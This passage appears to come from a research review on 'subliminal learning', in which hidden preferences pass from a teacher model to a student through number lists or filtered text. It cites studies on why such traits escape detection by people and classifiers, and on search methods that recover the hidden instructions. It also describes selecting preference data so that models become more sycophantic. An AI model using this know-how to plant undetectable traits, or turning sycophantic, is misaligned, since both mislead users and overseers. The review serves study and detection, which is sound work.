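A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose the teacher's weights have changed by a small amount Δ since the common starting point. For an input x, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) describes how small changes in the weights affect the output. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

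Δᵀ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ = ‖J(x)Δ‖²

A square can't be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whether x is a question about owls or a list of numbers. If the student had started from different weights, its own matrix would replace J(x)ᵀ, and the overlap could be negative.

This argument covers a small step and doesn't predict how strongly the trait will appear. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in many of the experiments only its instructions did. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such instructions act much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instructions, training the student on the teacher's numbers transferred almost nothing.

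Tang and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by using small models from the Pythia family, whose developers had varied the starting weights and the order of the original training data. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical rise among those students:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
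|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't necessary. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after long training that also made the student models worse at ordinary text. But when students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word instead of from finished lists, pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage.

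For a dataset such as Alpaca GPT-4-LLM, these results suggest that a hidden preference would pass more easily to another version of GPT-4 than to an unrelated model. But GPT-4's visible habits, such as its tone, can pass to any model trained on its answers.

### Why reading the data doesn't reveal the trait

The numbers generated by an owl-loving teacher model contain no visible reference to owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the original researchers tried having language models judge the data and also gave them the lists as examples in a prompt, but neither method identified the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

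Hadley and Gultepe argue that the numbers have no meaningful connection to owls. In their account, instructions about owls shift a model's choice of numbers through accidental connections among its weights. A student model with the same connections can recover the link to owls from the numbers, but a person or a different model can't. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the connections were meaningful, the noise should have obscured them. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that accidental connections are the only cause.

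Researchers disagree about how much of the signal lies in the order of the numbers. In earlier experiments with larger chatbots, shuffling the numbers largely removed the effect. Tang and colleagues drew new numbers at random, matching only how often the teacher used each number at the start of a reply, and still kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models. In another family of models, they kept only 5% to 36%. A statistical test might therefore detect that some datasets are unusual, but it wouldn't reveal which animal preference was the cause. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's stated favourite animal without any teacher by training it on random lists and skipping selected numbers.

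Reading the data is more useful when they are ordinary text. Feng and colleagues describe a related experiment in which a teacher model, told to favour something such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Filters remove every answer that refers to the favoured thing. The preference still reaches students, including some from other model families, but people and language models can often find subtle traces of it in the remaining answers.

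### Searching for the instructions behind a dataset

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) uses the model itself to find a hidden trait. If instructions about cats led a teacher model to generate certain numbers, the same instructions should make the original model assign those numbers a higher probability. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, no other instructions would make the numbers more probable. The task is then to search for the instructions that make them most probable.

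The method first adjusts a string of artificial word-like vectors until the model predicts the dataset well. The model then puts those vectors into words, and the method builds up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that fit the data best. On number lists from teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 runs produced instructions that named the right animal. Seven other methods of searching for the text never did.

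The search also found traits in datasets that had no effect on an ordinary student. When Hu and colleagues changed how they trained the students, for example by adjusting only the part of the model that represents individual words, the traits appeared. Whether a model adopts a trait in its data can therefore depend on training choices, which examining the data would not reveal.

The researchers also tested real preference comparisons. They used a technique called logit-linear selection to keep, for example, only the comparisons where telling a model to flatter the user would make it lean further towards the chosen answer. The answers were left unchanged, but models trained on these subsets became more sycophantic, even when a different model had been used for the selection. The search produced instructions that described the trait. A company that filters its comparisons with a language model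 could create the same kind of bias by accident.

The method is less certain to work on a dataset nobody has manipulated. HH-RLHF combines the choices of many workers, and those who judged harm had no shared definition of it, so a single prompt might describe their choices poorly. The dataset would still make a good test because some of its effects are known. A successful search of the harmlessness data should produce a prompt about apologising and failing to understand.
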